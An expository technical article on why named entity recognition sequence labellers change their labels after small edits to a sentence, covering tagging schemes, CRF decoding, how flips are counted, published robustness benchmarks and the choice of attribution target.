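# Explaining why sequence labellers change their predictions after small edits to the input

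## How a sequence labeller works and what there is to explain

A sequence labeller is a program that assigns one label to each word of a text. It is most often used for named entity recognition (NER), which means finding the names in a sentence and giving each a type such as person, place or organisation. Most labellers today are neural networks trained on labelled text. They score well on standard tests, but a small edit to a sentence can change their predictions even when the correct labels stay the same.

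Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023) give an example in *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*. A public English model from the software library Flair labels "Syria" as a location in the sentence "It was the second costly blunder by Syria in four minutes." When "Hyderabad" replaces "Syria", the model labels it as an organisation. If "minutes" is also changed to "hours", the label returns to location. Srinivasan and Vajjala hold that the place name should be labelled as a location in all three sentences.

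The name swap is a debatable example because the sentence reads like a sports report, where a city's name often stands for a club, so "organisation" is a defensible label for Hyderabad. The label change after the edit to the time word is harder to justify, since how far apart the blunders came has no bearing on whether Hyderabad is a club or a city. Srinivasan and Vajjala make the same argument about two more cases, from a model in the toolkit Stanza. "Victoria" in a cricket score changes from organisation to location when the full stop after it becomes a colon, and "Indianapolis" changes from location to organisation when the verb "closes" becomes "begins". They grant that the right label is debatable in both cases, but object to the label changing after these edits.

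Their error analysis ends by suggesting that explainable NLP (natural language processing) might help to show why predictions "fluctuate even for minimal perturbations in input text". Explainable NLP is a family of methods for finding out what in a model's input or workings produced its output. They did not try it, and the tools were not ready-made. One popular method, LIME, deletes words at random and fits a simple model to the results. As late as June 2026, *Explanation-Guided Medical Named Entity Recognition with Stability and Boundary Awareness* reported that LIME often gives unstable word-level explanations for sequence labelling, and that existing methods usually ignore where an entity begins and ends.

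### From words to label scores

A labeller labels each word separately, but a name can span several words. *Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning* (Ramshaw and Marcus, 1995) addressed this for noun phrases by encoding the phrase structure in the tags of individual words. In the form now usual for names, B marks the first word of a name, I marks any later word of it, and O marks a word outside all names. "George Washington went to Washington" is labelled B-PER, I-PER, O, O, B-LOC. The Flair model has four entity types (person, location, organisation, miscellaneous), which makes nine labels under this scheme.

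The choice of scheme can make a word's label change even when the phrase it belongs to does not. In *Representing Text Chunks*, Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra compare seven formats on a sentence that contains "in Hong Kong Monday". Under the original 1995 rule, a phrase starts with B only if it directly follows another phrase, so "Monday" gets a B. If "on" is inserted before "Monday", the label becomes I, though "Monday" is still a one-word phrase. Under the later rule, every first word gets a B, so the label stays the same. The format made little difference to accuracy in their tests. Another variant, IOBES, adds E for the last word of a name and S for a one-word name, so four entity types need seventeen labels. Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016) used it in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition* and saw no significant gain over the simpler scheme.

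The units a model processes are called tokens. In some labellers, each token is a word or a punctuation mark. Models like *BERT* (2018), a widely used network first trained on large amounts of raw text, split many words into smaller pieces called subwords. For NER, *BERT* passes only the first piece of each word to the classifier, which *GLiNER* (Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues, 2023) calls a standard choice. The label of a long name therefore depends on the vector of its first piece, although that vector also carries information from the other pieces. Swapping one name for another can also change the number of pieces, so that the original and edited sentences no longer line up token by token.

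The encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the sentence around it. Lample and colleagues used two recurrent networks, one reading the sentence from left to right and one from right to left, and joined their outputs at each word. *BERT* uses attention, which makes each token's vector depend on every other token, both to its left and to its right. A last layer then converts each vector into one score per label. For a sentence of *n* tokens and *K* labels, the result is a table *P* with *n* rows, one of them for "Hyderabad", and *K* columns, where $P_{i,j}$ is the score of label *j* at token *i*.

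### Picking labels one by one or all together

The simplest way to finish is to take the highest score in each row. A softmax turns the row into probabilities:

$$p(y_i = j \mid X) = \frac{e^{P_{i,j}}}{\sum_{k} e^{P_{i,k}}}$$

Here *X* is the sentence and $y_i$ is the label of token *i*. *BERT* does NER this way. The model picks each label independently of the others, but the scores for different tokens are related because the encoder has already mixed the context into every row. Changing "minutes" to "hours" can therefore shift the scores of "Hyderabad" three words earlier.

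Independent picks can produce nonsense, such as a B-LOC followed by an I-PER, a place name that continues as a person. Lample and colleagues therefore put a conditional random field (CRF) on top of the encoder. A CRF scores whole label sequences. It adds a second table *A*, learned in training, whose entry $A_{j,k}$ is the score for label *k* coming directly after label *j*. The score of a complete sequence *y* is

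$$s(X, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P_{i,\,y_i} + \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} A_{y_{i-1},\,y_i}$$

where the first sum collects the label scores and the second the transition scores. An artificial label opens the sequence at position 0 and another closes it at position *n* + 1. A softmax over all possible sequences turns these scores into probabilities, and the model outputs the sequence with the highest score. Nothing in this formula forbids an illegal sequence. The sum over possibilities includes the malformed ones too, and training has to push their transition scores down.

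With nine labels the twelve tokens of the Syria sentence (counting the full stop) allow 9¹², or about 282 billion, label sequences. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without listing them. *Named Entity Recognition with stack residual LSTM and trainable bias decoding* (2017) describes it as filling a table with one row per label and one column per position. Each cell holds the score of the best partial sequence that ends in that label at that position:

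$$V_i(k) = P_{i,k} + \max_{j}\,\bigl[V_{i-1}(j) + A_{j,k}\bigr]$$

The algorithm also stores which previous label *j* gave the maximum. At the end of the sentence, it takes the best final score and follows the stored labels back to the start. For the Syria sentence, the algorithm adds a transition score about 900 times.

The same encoder can take either a softmax or a CRF as its output layer. *MatSciBERT* (2021), a model for materials science, has a version with each, and *Portuguese Named Entity Recognition using BERT-CRF* (2019) adds a CRF to *BERT*.

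The model behind the Hyderabad example has a CRF and does not use subwords. According to its documentation, Flair represents each word by concatenating three vectors. One is a GloVe vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs. The other two come from character-level language models of the kind that *Contextual String Embeddings for Sequence Labeling* (Akbik, Blythe and Vollgraf, 2018) introduced. These networks learn to predict the next character of a text, one running forwards and the other backwards. The three vectors then go through a bidirectional recurrent network and into the CRF, as *Towards Robust Named Entity Recognition for Historic German* (2019) describes for a tagger of the same design.

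This already narrows down where the puzzling change can come from. The two Hyderabad sentences are identical up to and including "Hyderabad", so its GloVe vector and its forward character vector are identical as well. The difference between "minutes" and "hours" has to arrive from the right, through the backward character model or the recurrent network. The CRF looks like one more route, but if the words on either side of "Hyderabad" keep the label O, it is not. Take the sequence that labels Hyderabad a location and the one that labels it an organisation, with everything else equal. The difference between their scores is

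$$P_{i,\mathrm{LOC}} - P_{i,\mathrm{ORG}} + \bigl(A_{\mathrm{O},\mathrm{LOC}} + A_{\mathrm{LOC},\mathrm{O}} - A_{\mathrm{O},\mathrm{ORG}} - A_{\mathrm{ORG},\mathrm{O}}\bigr)$$

and the part in brackets is the same number in every sentence. It can favour one type over the other across the board, but it cannot account for a change between two sentences. That has to come from Hyderabad's own row of label scores. Names of several words are another matter. There a shifted score at one word can drag its neighbour's label along even if the neighbour's own row has not moved.

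### Labellers without a label for every token

Some newer systems do the same task without tagging tokens. GLiNER (Zaratiana and colleagues) takes the text and the names of the wanted entity types as input. It lists every span of up to twelve words, scores each span's match with each type from 0 to 1, and discards matches scoring 0.5 or less. It then repeatedly accepts the highest-scoring remaining span that does not overlap one already chosen. *The Million-Label NER* (2026) also lists spans, while *GLiNER multi-task* (2024) returns to scoring each token as the beginning, inside or end of an entity, and averages the inside scores over a span. GLiNER has no label for non-entities, as Dorkin and Sirts (2024) point out in *GliLem*, so there is no "O" score to compete with the "person" score. When such a model misses a person's name, either the "person" score did not exceed a fixed threshold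 or the model chose an overlapping span instead.

A prompted language model, such as ChatGPT following written instructions, has no table of label scores either. Zaratiana and colleagues reproduce a prompt for listing entities with their types, and the model generates the list piece by piece. The closest equivalent to a label score is the probability of a word such as "location" where an entity's type belongs in the list, given the text and everything the model has written so far. An entity early in the list can therefore affect the type of a later one.

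### The vocabulary of a diagnosis

An edited pair is a sentence and a slightly changed copy whose correct labels are known to correspond. The two sentences may differ in the name itself, as with Syria and Hyderabad, or in a nearby word, as with minutes and hours. A flip occurs when the predicted label differs between the two sentences but the correct label does not. It is not a flip if the model makes the same mistake on both sentences, or if the predicted label changes because the edit changed the correct label.

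The margin is the score of one label, or of one label sequence, minus the score of its rival. A flip is a change in the margin's sign, so the size of a change alone does not determine whether the prediction flips. An edit that lowers the margin from 6 to 1 does not cause a flip, but a much smaller change from 0.1 to −0.1 does.

An attribution assigns each input feature, usually each token, a number for how much it contributed to a target score. The target score is the single number from the model's output to be explained, and someone has to choose it. *Interpreto* (2025) presents a software library for such methods that lets users specify which output to explain. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that single-token numbers leave out effects that two words have only jointly. The part of an edit's effect that depends on another word being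 present is called an interaction. The Hyderabad example doesn't show whether there is an interaction, because it lacks a fourth sentence with both "Syria" and "hours". Without it, we can't tell whether "hours" pushes any name towards location or only this one.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the faithfulness of an explanation as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and its plausibility as how convincing it is to people. A heat map that highlights "blunder" in the Hyderabad sentence would be plausible, because the word suggests a team rather than a city. It would be faithful only if the organisation score in fact depends on "blunder", which readers can't determine from the heat map alone.

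An explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust the odd-looking explanations, even though every explanation would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and some counterexample can always be found. There is no settled way to measure that degree, because the model's decision process cannot be observed directly, and Sun still calls faithfulness an "open validation problem".

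Even a faithful attribution can mislead its reader. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed fifty people 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded at random, and asked how important a given word had been to the model. Although the shading showed the importance directly, people still rated short words lower. A reader may well think "Hyderabad" mattered more than "in" even when both have the same shade.

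### Three different questions

"Why did the model do that?" can mean at least three things here: why the model gave this label, why the label changed after the edit, and why the model is fragile in general.

Miller (2018) distinguishes the first two in *Contrastive Explanation*. "Why P rather than Q?" compares what happened with something that did not, such as the label the questioner expected. An example is why Hyderabad is an organisation rather than a location in the "minutes" sentence. "Why P but Q?" compares two things that both happened, in different cases. An example is why Hyderabad is an organisation in the "minutes" sentence but a location in the "hours" sentence.

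The answers can differ completely. The capital letter, the preceding "by" and the word "blunder" may all have raised the organisation score, and a faithful attribution would list them. All three are also in the "hours" sentence, where the label is location, so none of them explains the change by itself. Miller builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that an explanation of a contrast must cite a causal difference between the two cases. Whoever made the edited pair already knows one such difference, that "minutes" became "hours", so a heat map that highlights the edited word adds nothing new. An explanation still needs to show how this edit moved the margin so far, which parts of the model it acted through, and which unchanged words contributed.

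*EXSEQREG* (Güngör, Güngör and Uskudarli, 2020) presents an explanation method for sequence labellers, tested on Turkish and Finnish names. It distinguishes outcome explanations, which concern one specific input, from model explanations. Srinivasan and Vajjala's suggestion, read literally, calls for a model explanation because general fragility is a question about the model, but their evidence at that point is a few single cases involving a time word, a verb and a colon. The correct explanations of these cases might have nothing in common. The margin between labels may also have been close to zero in all of them before the edit. If so, the edited word matters little, and the question is why the model separates places from organisations so weakly in sports reports.

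## Measuring the flips before explaining them

Srinivasan and Vajjala chose the Hyderabad, Victoria and Indianapolis cases as illustrations, so these cases can't show how often flips happen or whether most are the same kind of mistake. Measuring either takes some care, because the usual NER score doesn't count flips.

### Building the pairs

Measuring flips requires a set of sentences with known labels and an edit that should leave those labels correct. The edit can replace the names or change the words around them. Srinivasan and Vajjala did both. To replace names, they either shuffled all names of one type around the test set or drew new ones from Faker, a software library that makes up names for a chosen country. To change the surrounding words, they either hid up to three words outside any name and had a language model fill the gaps, or had the paraphrasing tool QuillBot rewrite the sentence.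 A fifth method combined shuffled names with refilled gaps.

The next step is to check that the original labels are still correct after the edit. They may not be if a language model fills the gaps, because it may insert a new name. In one of Srinivasan and Vajjala's Hindi examples, a vehicle "put into service" in 1948 becomes one put "in China". If "China" keeps the O label of the word it replaced, the evaluation counts an error when a labeller correctly marks it as a place.

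Part of this check can run automatically. *Automated Testing and Improvement of Named Entity Recognition Systems* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents TIN, a program that needs no labelled data. TIN swaps verbs, adjectives or noun phrases, turns statements into questions, or shuffles names of the same type within a sentence. It discards swaps where the cosine similarity between the old and new words' *BERT* vectors is below 0.65, and sentences that a language model scores as much less natural than the original. It then flags every pair in which the predictions differ. Yu and colleagues read 784 flagged pairs from four NER systems and found a real error in 702 of them, or 90%. In the other 82 pairs, either the edit must have changed the correct label or more than one label must have been acceptable, because otherwise two different predictions couldn't both be right.

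The share of flagged pairs that contain an error depends heavily on the choice of edits. On CoNLL-2003, a standard set of labelled news stories, it was 96% for TIN, 24% for BERT-Attack and 28% for Clare. The last two are programs that search for edits that break a model, and most of the failures they found were not the labeller's errors.

Human checking is slower but catches more. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to write the edits and paid annotators to check them in two rounds. In the first round, annotators judged whether each edit was the intended one and whether the sentence was still fluent. They kept 93% of the rewrites into casual style but only half of the edits that swapped a simple word for one with a prefix or suffix. In the second round, annotators labelled the edited sentences without seeing the original labels. Sentences they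 marked "not sure" were dropped.

The next step is to align the two sentences. Each word outside the edit is matched to itself, even if its position has shifted. A replaced name is best treated as one unit, however many words or subwords it has, so that a one-word country name can be compared with a three-word one. Yu and colleagues compare only entities that occur in both sentences. In one of their pairs, "independent" becomes "American" in a sentence about media outlets. The model labels "American" as miscellaneous, but the program ignores this because the word does not occur in the original sentence. It counts a flip later in the sentence, where the label for "BBC News Russian" changes from organisation to miscellaneous. Paraphrases are the hardest to align. Srinivasan and Vajjala dropped every paraphrase whose names they couldn't match automatically, which left 399 of roughly 500 sentences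 from CoNLL-2003.

The last step is to sort the flips by the kind of error. Yu and colleagues sorted 468 errors into four kinds. Wrong types made up 34% (the city Mekelle labelled as a person), wrong boundaries 29% ("Project Atratum" split into two entities), spurious entities 20% ("halfway" labelled as a number) and missed entities 17% (the space agency ESA left unlabelled). The labels being confused depend on the kind of error, since a missed entity receives O instead of its correct label, while an entity given the wrong type receives another entity label.

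### How F1 stays level while labels move

Most NER studies report F1, which combines two shares. Precision *P* is the share of predicted entities that are right, and recall *R* is the share of true entities that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An entity usually counts as correct only if the labeller gets its type and both its boundaries right. The original and edited test sets each get a single score, which doesn't show which names the labeller got right. Each of the ten invented pairs below has one name, and the labeller always gets its boundaries right.

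| Pair | Correct type | Prediction, original | Prediction, edited | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | various | right | right | no |
| 6 | location | location | organisation | yes |
| 7 | organisation | organisation | location | yes |
| 8 | location | organisation | location | yes |
| 9 | person | organisation | person | yes |
| 10 | location | organisation | miscellaneous | yes |

The labeller gets seven names right both before and after the edits, so F1 stays at 0.70 even though half the labels have flipped. The flips in pairs 6 and 7 offset those in pairs 8 and 9, and pair 10 changes from one wrong label to another, which doesn't affect F1.

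Two scores do set limits on the number of flips, at least when the model makes one prediction per name. Let *a* be the share of names it gets right before the edit and *b* the share after. The flips can't be fewer than the net change. They also can't outnumber the wrong answers in the two runs together, because every flip involves at least one wrong answer:

$$|a - b| \;\le\; \text{share of flips} \;\le\; (1 - a) + (1 - b)$$

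*Model Stability with Continuous Data Updates* (Liu et al., 2022) gives an example in which two versions of a classifier score 95% and 96% on a hundred test items. Between 1% and 9% of the predictions may have changed. The second version may have corrected one mistake and changed nothing else, or it may have corrected all five old mistakes and made four new ones.

The effect is large in current language models, though the evidence comes from question answering, not labelling. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tests the effect of putting about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before exam questions. This is far more text than the edits discussed here, but just as irrelevant to the answer. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro changed by 0.0 points. However, its chance of answering a given question correctly rose or fell by 4.3 points on average, and it fell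 by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 between models on this test. If labellers behave the same way, knowing which sentences flip one model's predictions is little help in predicting which will flip another's.

### What edited test sets did to labellers

The largest drops come from *RockNER* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2021). It replaced names in OntoNotes, a large English collection with eighteen entity types, with names of the same narrow class from the database Wikidata, for example swapping one big city for another. It also used a language model to replace context words. The best labeller tested combined RoBERTa, a successor of *BERT*, with a CRF. Its F1 fell from 92.4 to 87.2 when only the context changed, to 63.4 when only the names changed, and to 58.5 when both did.

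These figures are close to worst-case because Lin and colleagues chose difficult edits. They ran the NER systems on candidate names without any surrounding text and kept those the systems got wrong. Among the refilled sentences, they chose those that hurt the weakest labeller. The results therefore show that damaging edits are easy to find, but they don't measure how often an ordinary edit does damage.

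Lin and colleagues also broke the errors down by span and type, starting from each true name. The labeller got 63% of the replaced names fully right. It gave 14% the wrong type with the right boundaries and 9% the right type with the wrong boundaries, got both wrong for 3%, and missed 11%. In a second set of figures, given for comparison, 86% were fully right, 4% had only the wrong type, 2% had only the wrong boundaries and 7% were missed. Lin and colleagues describe this second set as the original test data, but the labeller's recall on that data was 91.8%, not 86%. The percentages fit the 494 names that the attack left in place, so the comparison is between different names, not the same names before and after editing. They conclude that most of the extra errors are type errors, but they count missed names as type errors. Without the missed names, wrong types with correct boundaries account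 for about 10 of the 24 points lost, and wrong boundaries with the correct type for about 7.

They also found little overlap between the names mislabelled when only names changed and those mislabelled when only context changed (4% of the combined set). An explanation based on name swaps may therefore not apply to flips caused by context edits, such as changing "minutes" to "hours".

Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022), in *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, also used OntoNotes but did not select for failures. They made six edited test sets, five with new person names and one with new place names, and ran three popular software libraries on them. Thai women's names lowered Stanza's overall F1 only from 88.7 to 85.6, but its F1 on person names fell from 93.3 to 80.8. Irish place names lowered the overall score to 80.9 and the score for countries, cities and states from 95.2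 to 68.4. The overall score averages over eighteen entity types, which dilutes the effect of an edit to one of them. Another set renamed every person in the corpus "Dodo". Stanza's F1 on person names barely changed (93.3 to 93.0), while that of another library, SparkNLP, fell from 93.1 to 83.0.

They suspect that the models memorise names, and that this hurts the labelling of place names more because 76% of the place-name words in the test set also occur in the training data, compared with 61% of the person-name words. Another possible factor is that they filled every word after the first in a longer place name with a generic place suffix, so some of the new names may not look like real places.

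Srinivasan and Vajjala extended the tests to English, German and Hindi, using six datasets. They made five edited versions of each English dataset and four of each of the others, because they had no reliable paraphraser outside English, for a total of 27 edited test sets. In the table, the English columns cover news (CoNLL-2003), social media (WNUT-17) and a mix of Wikipedia sentences, questions and search queries (MultiCoNER). The English scores come from TNER, a library of transformer labellers, and the rest from a multilingual BERT that Srinivasan and Vajjala trained for the task.

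| F1 after the edit | CoNLL English | WNUT-17 English | MultiCoNER English | CoNLL German | MultiCoNER German | MultiCoNER Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled names | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Faker names | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Refilled context | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Paraphrase | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.64 | – | – | – |
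| Shuffled names and refilled context | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The paraphrase row looks worst on two English datasets, but it is based on fewer than 400 sentences per dataset, whereas the full CoNLL test set has 3,684. Srinivasan and Vajjala warn against comparing this row directly with the others.

On WNUT-17, three of the five edited sets have a higher score than the original. Faker's names may raise the score because they are more ordinary than the ones people use on social media, but this can't explain the higher score on the shuffled names, which come from the same test set. A higher score doesn't show that the model is stable, because a prediction that becomes correct after the edit has also flipped.

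For English news, F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.82 when both names and context changed. If we treat F1 loosely as the share of names the model gets right, the limits above imply that between 9 and 27 names in every hundred flipped. The published scores can't narrow this range, because that would require comparing the two predictions for each name.

Srinivasan and Vajjala also asked whether the model missed the names or only got their types wrong. They compared a strict score, which requires the right span and type, with an "exact" score, which requires only the right span. In English news the strict score fell by 9 points and the exact score by 3, so most of the loss came from wrong types. The results differ for German and Hindi, which they report in an appendix. Since the two scores have the same denominator, dividing strict by exact gives the share of correctly found spans that also had the right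 type, shown in the last column here.

| | Strict F1 | Exact F1 | Right type, given the right span |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (CoNLL) | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.95 → 0.92 | 96% → 89% |
| German (MultiCoNER) | 0.73 → 0.61 | 0.81 → 0.73 | 90% → 84% |
| Hindi (MultiCoNER) | 0.62 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 0.61 | 85% → 79% |

Typing got worse by 6 or 7 points in all three languages, but the loss in finding names varied from 3 points in English to 8 in German and 12 in Hindi. A diagnosis limited to confusions between types, such as location and organisation, would suit the English news model but miss much of what went wrong in Hindi. The variation may not be due to language alone, because the German and Hindi data come from a different collection with six entity types.

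### Newer models

Otmakhova and colleagues' *FLUKE*, whose later version covers reasoning models, has the widest set of edits. For NER it uses Wikipedia sentences with eight entity types and seventeen kinds of edit, with about a hundred sentences for each. The models are three older networks trained for the task (*BERT*, GPT-2 and T5), three prompted language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1), and two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer (GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1). The "unrobustness" score is

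$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|$$

where $o_i$ is the F1 on the original sentence *i* and $m_i$ the F1 on its edited copy. Because of the absolute value, gains and losses in different sentences add up and don't cancel.

| *U* on NER | Names and objects from other regions | Capitalisation | Punctuation | Synonyms and similar swaps | Spelling | Discourse markers ("and", "after") | Average of all seventeen edits |
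|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 25.1 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| GPT-2 | 27.6 | 19.3 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 8.6 |
| T5 | 29.0 | 13.1 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 26.0 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 27.0 | 15.3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 | 22.0 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
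| DeepSeek R1 | 27.8 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 9.4 | 11.4 | 8.7 | 13.0 |

Swapping in names from less familiar regions has by far the largest effect on every model. Most of the models' changes under this edit are improvements, the opposite of what Vajjala and Balasubramaniam found with Thai and Irish names. The edits closest to the Syria case, such as a changed punctuation mark or a synonym, move the score by 4 to 9 points for most models. General language models are not clearly steadier than a small BERT trained for the task.

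*U* still doesn't count flips. If the model labels only one of a sentence's two names correctly before the edit and only the other afterwards, the sentence's F1 doesn't change and it adds nothing to *U*. Some edits also change the correct labels. The annotators' labels differed from the original ones in every sentence with regional names, presumably because the list of entities now contains different names. Otmakhova and colleagues therefore score each version of a sentence against its own labels, which is fair to the model but mixes flips with changes in how hard the sentence is. The published figures also probably contain an error, because the rows for casual style and text length are identical to the decimal for BERT, GPT-2 and T5.

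The reasoning models' high scores should be read with particular caution because Otmakhova and colleagues ran both models at temperature 1, where a model picks its words partly at random, and the other prompted models at temperature 0. A reasoning model could therefore give two different answers to the same sentence, and *U* would count the difference as fragility. Consistent with this, DeepSeek R1 scores at least 8.2 on every kind of edit and GPT-5 at least 6.3, even when the edit is trivial, whereas Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 score below 2 on several.

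Zhang and colleagues show how to correct for such noise. They asked a model each question twenty times without the added text and twenty times with it. Then they drew mock "before" and "after" groups from the unaltered runs alone, measured how much these differed by chance, and subtracted that amount from the observed difference. *FLUKE* does not correct its NER scores this way, so they are weak evidence that reasoning makes a labeller more fragile.

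*Brittlebench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, which is newer than GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, on general benchmarks and found that word-level edits lowered its scores about as much as those of openly available models. All these figures are hard to compare, however, because each study programs its own slightly different version of an edit, as *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of 68 standard text edits, points out. For example, Srinivasan and Vajjala filled gaps with whatever the language model produced, while Lin and colleagues took only words it ranked between 100th and 200th and then kept the sentences that hurt the labeller most.

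### When two labels are defensible

The definition of a flip assumes a known correct label, but the correct labels for Victoria and Indianapolis are unclear. The cricket score reads, in outline, "Tasmania 352 for three v Victoria", and Srinivasan and Vajjala give location as the correct label for Tasmania and organisation for Victoria. Both names stand for state teams, so these reference labels are inconsistent. After the edit, the model labels both as locations. This counts as a new error in F1, although the labelling is now more consistent.

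Similarly, the reference label for Indianapolis is location, but the sentence continues "with games at Kansas City and Cincinnati", and teams play games, so the model's switch to organisation is arguably an improvement. Neither case shows that the edit made the prediction worse, so it would be a mistake to explain either change as an error.

Shuffling names also produces examples with doubtful labels. In one, "told Reuters" becomes "told Watford", and Watford is labelled an organisation because it is a football club in the sentence the name came from. A reader might take it for the town. Organisations had the largest fall in Srinivasan and Vajjala's English test, from 0.89 to 0.75 on the strict score, and they suggest that not every organisation suits every context. Some of that fall is probably due to the test set rather than the model.

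People find these sentences hard too. For the three NER edits where Otmakhova and colleagues give figures, majority agreement among annotators was between 59% and 67%, compared with 84% for judging the sentiment of negated sentences. It is sensible to have people label each sentence of a pair without seeing the other, and to count a changed prediction as a flip only where they agree that the correct label is the same. The remaining pairs can go into a separate group, since the model may be undecided between two labels for the same reason that people are. However, in Zhang and colleagues' tests, ambiguous questions were no more likely to shift than clear ones. Larger shifts were modestly correlated with the model's own uncertainty before the irrelevant text was added (a rank correlation of 0.21), but that uncertainty did not predict the direction of the shift.

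### Flips that come from retraining

An ordinary labeller with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same sentence, so if its label for "Indianapolis" changes within a pair, the edit caused the change. The flip is weaker evidence about that kind of model, or about the training data, because another training run might have produced a model without it.

Liu and colleagues measured how much labels move when nothing but the training data changes slightly. They trained each model ten times from the same random starting point, each time leaving out a different 1% of the data. Then they compared the models two at a time. For models *i* and *j*, the "jitter" is the share of all tokens in the test set that get different labels:

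$$J_{i,j} = \frac{\text{tokens labelled differently by } i \text{ and } j}{\text{all tokens}}$$

They averaged this over all pairs of models. Both tasks involved labelling details such as destinations, one in flight queries and the other in commands to a voice assistant. Average jitter ranged from 0.98% for a plain recurrent network on the flight queries to 11.52% for an encoder-decoder model, which generates its labels one after another, on the voice commands. Adding a CRF to the recurrent network raised jitter from 0.98% to 1.56% on the flight queries and from 3.08% to 4.07% on the voice commands.

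A small rate of change per token can affect many sentences. At 1.56%, up to 19% of twelve-token sentences could contain a change. For this reason, *Reducing Model Jitter* (2022), a paper on turning commands into structured instructions, uses the stricter measure of whether the whole output is identical from one training run to the next.

Retraining can also change F1 more than an edit does. When Vajjala and Balasubramaniam trained the spaCy library on ten random train-test splits of OntoNotes, its F1 ranged from 88.0 to 92.2. That range is wider than the drop in overall score from any of their person-name edits. It also complicates attempts to fix flips by retraining on edited sentences, as Srinivasan and Vajjala did, because some labels would change after any retraining.

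The control is to train several copies of the labeller that differ only in their random starting point or in a small part of the training data, and to run both sentences of every pair through all of them. If "Indianapolis" flips in nine copies out of ten, the cause is likely to lie in the training data or the design of the model. If it flips in only one, the explanation applies to that copy alone. Even one extra copy helps. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that, on every chemistry dataset tested, disagreement between two trained models was a better guide to which predictions would change on retraining than one model's uncertainty. Whether this also holds for labellers is an open question, but anyone who can train the model can easily check. A model like Flair's public English one is published as a single copy, so a user without the training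 data can explain only that copy's flips.

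## Choosing which score to explain

A text classifier makes one prediction per text, and the target score is usually that of the predicted class. A labeller with nine labels produces 108 label scores for the twelve tokens of the Syria sentence, and a CRF also scores every complete label sequence. Any of these scores, or the difference between two of them, can be the target. The choice matters because some targets don't change when a label flips.

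### Whether attribution applies to labellers at all

Some researchers doubt that attribution suits this task. Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022), in *Square One Bias in NLP*, state that attribution methods cannot "directly" provide rationales (the words that justify a prediction) for sequence labellers. They make this claim in half a sentence of a paper about how narrow most NLP experiments are, and give no argument for it. Younes (2025), in *DeformAr*, a doctoral thesis comparing Arabic and English NER, repeats the claim, adds that each token has its own label, and leaves attribution out of the analysis for that reason. Younes knows of one tool that adapts attribution methods to NER, *AllenNLP Interpret*.

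One working tool is enough to show that the obstacle is not fundamental, and a larger test now exists. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen explanation methods on labellers for scanned forms and receipts. They define one target per word, the probability of the predicted label at the word's first subword, so a document of *K* words has *K* targets and *K* attributions. This takes less computation than it might seem, because when a method removes a word and reruns the model, that one run shows the effect on all *K* targets, and gradient methods can share a single forward pass.

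No single heat map explains a labeller's whole output. This matters less when comparing an input with its edited version, because the changed label shows which of the *K* predictions needs explaining. The practical problem is software support. The attribution module of *Interpreto*, for example, supports text classifiers and text generators but not token classifiers, so its users would have to write the code that turns a labeller's output into one number.

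### One label at one word

The label's probability, which Saifullah and colleagues use, is easy to read, but the softmax makes it depend on all the other labels' scores for that token. The probability of "organisation" can therefore fall simply because the score of "person" rose. *Interpreto* offers raw scores, probabilities and log-probabilities, and uses raw scores by default for this reason.

Probabilities also hardly move when the model is confident. Suppose only two labels have a realistic chance. If an edit lowers the margin between them from 6 to 4, the leading label's probability falls from 99.8% to 98.2%. An equal drop in the margin, from 1 to −1, lowers the probability from 73% to 27%. An attribution based on probabilities would therefore assign almost no effect to the first edit, although it made a third of the change needed to flip the label.

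The raw score avoids both problems but introduces another. Adding 1 to all nine scores in a token's row changes no prediction, yet a word with this effect would get a large attribution. The prediction can also change when the explained score does not. Suppose that changing "minutes" to "hours" leaves Hyderabad's organisation score at 5.0 but raises its location score from 4.5 to 5.5. The label changes from organisation to location, but an explanation of the organisation score would show no effect.

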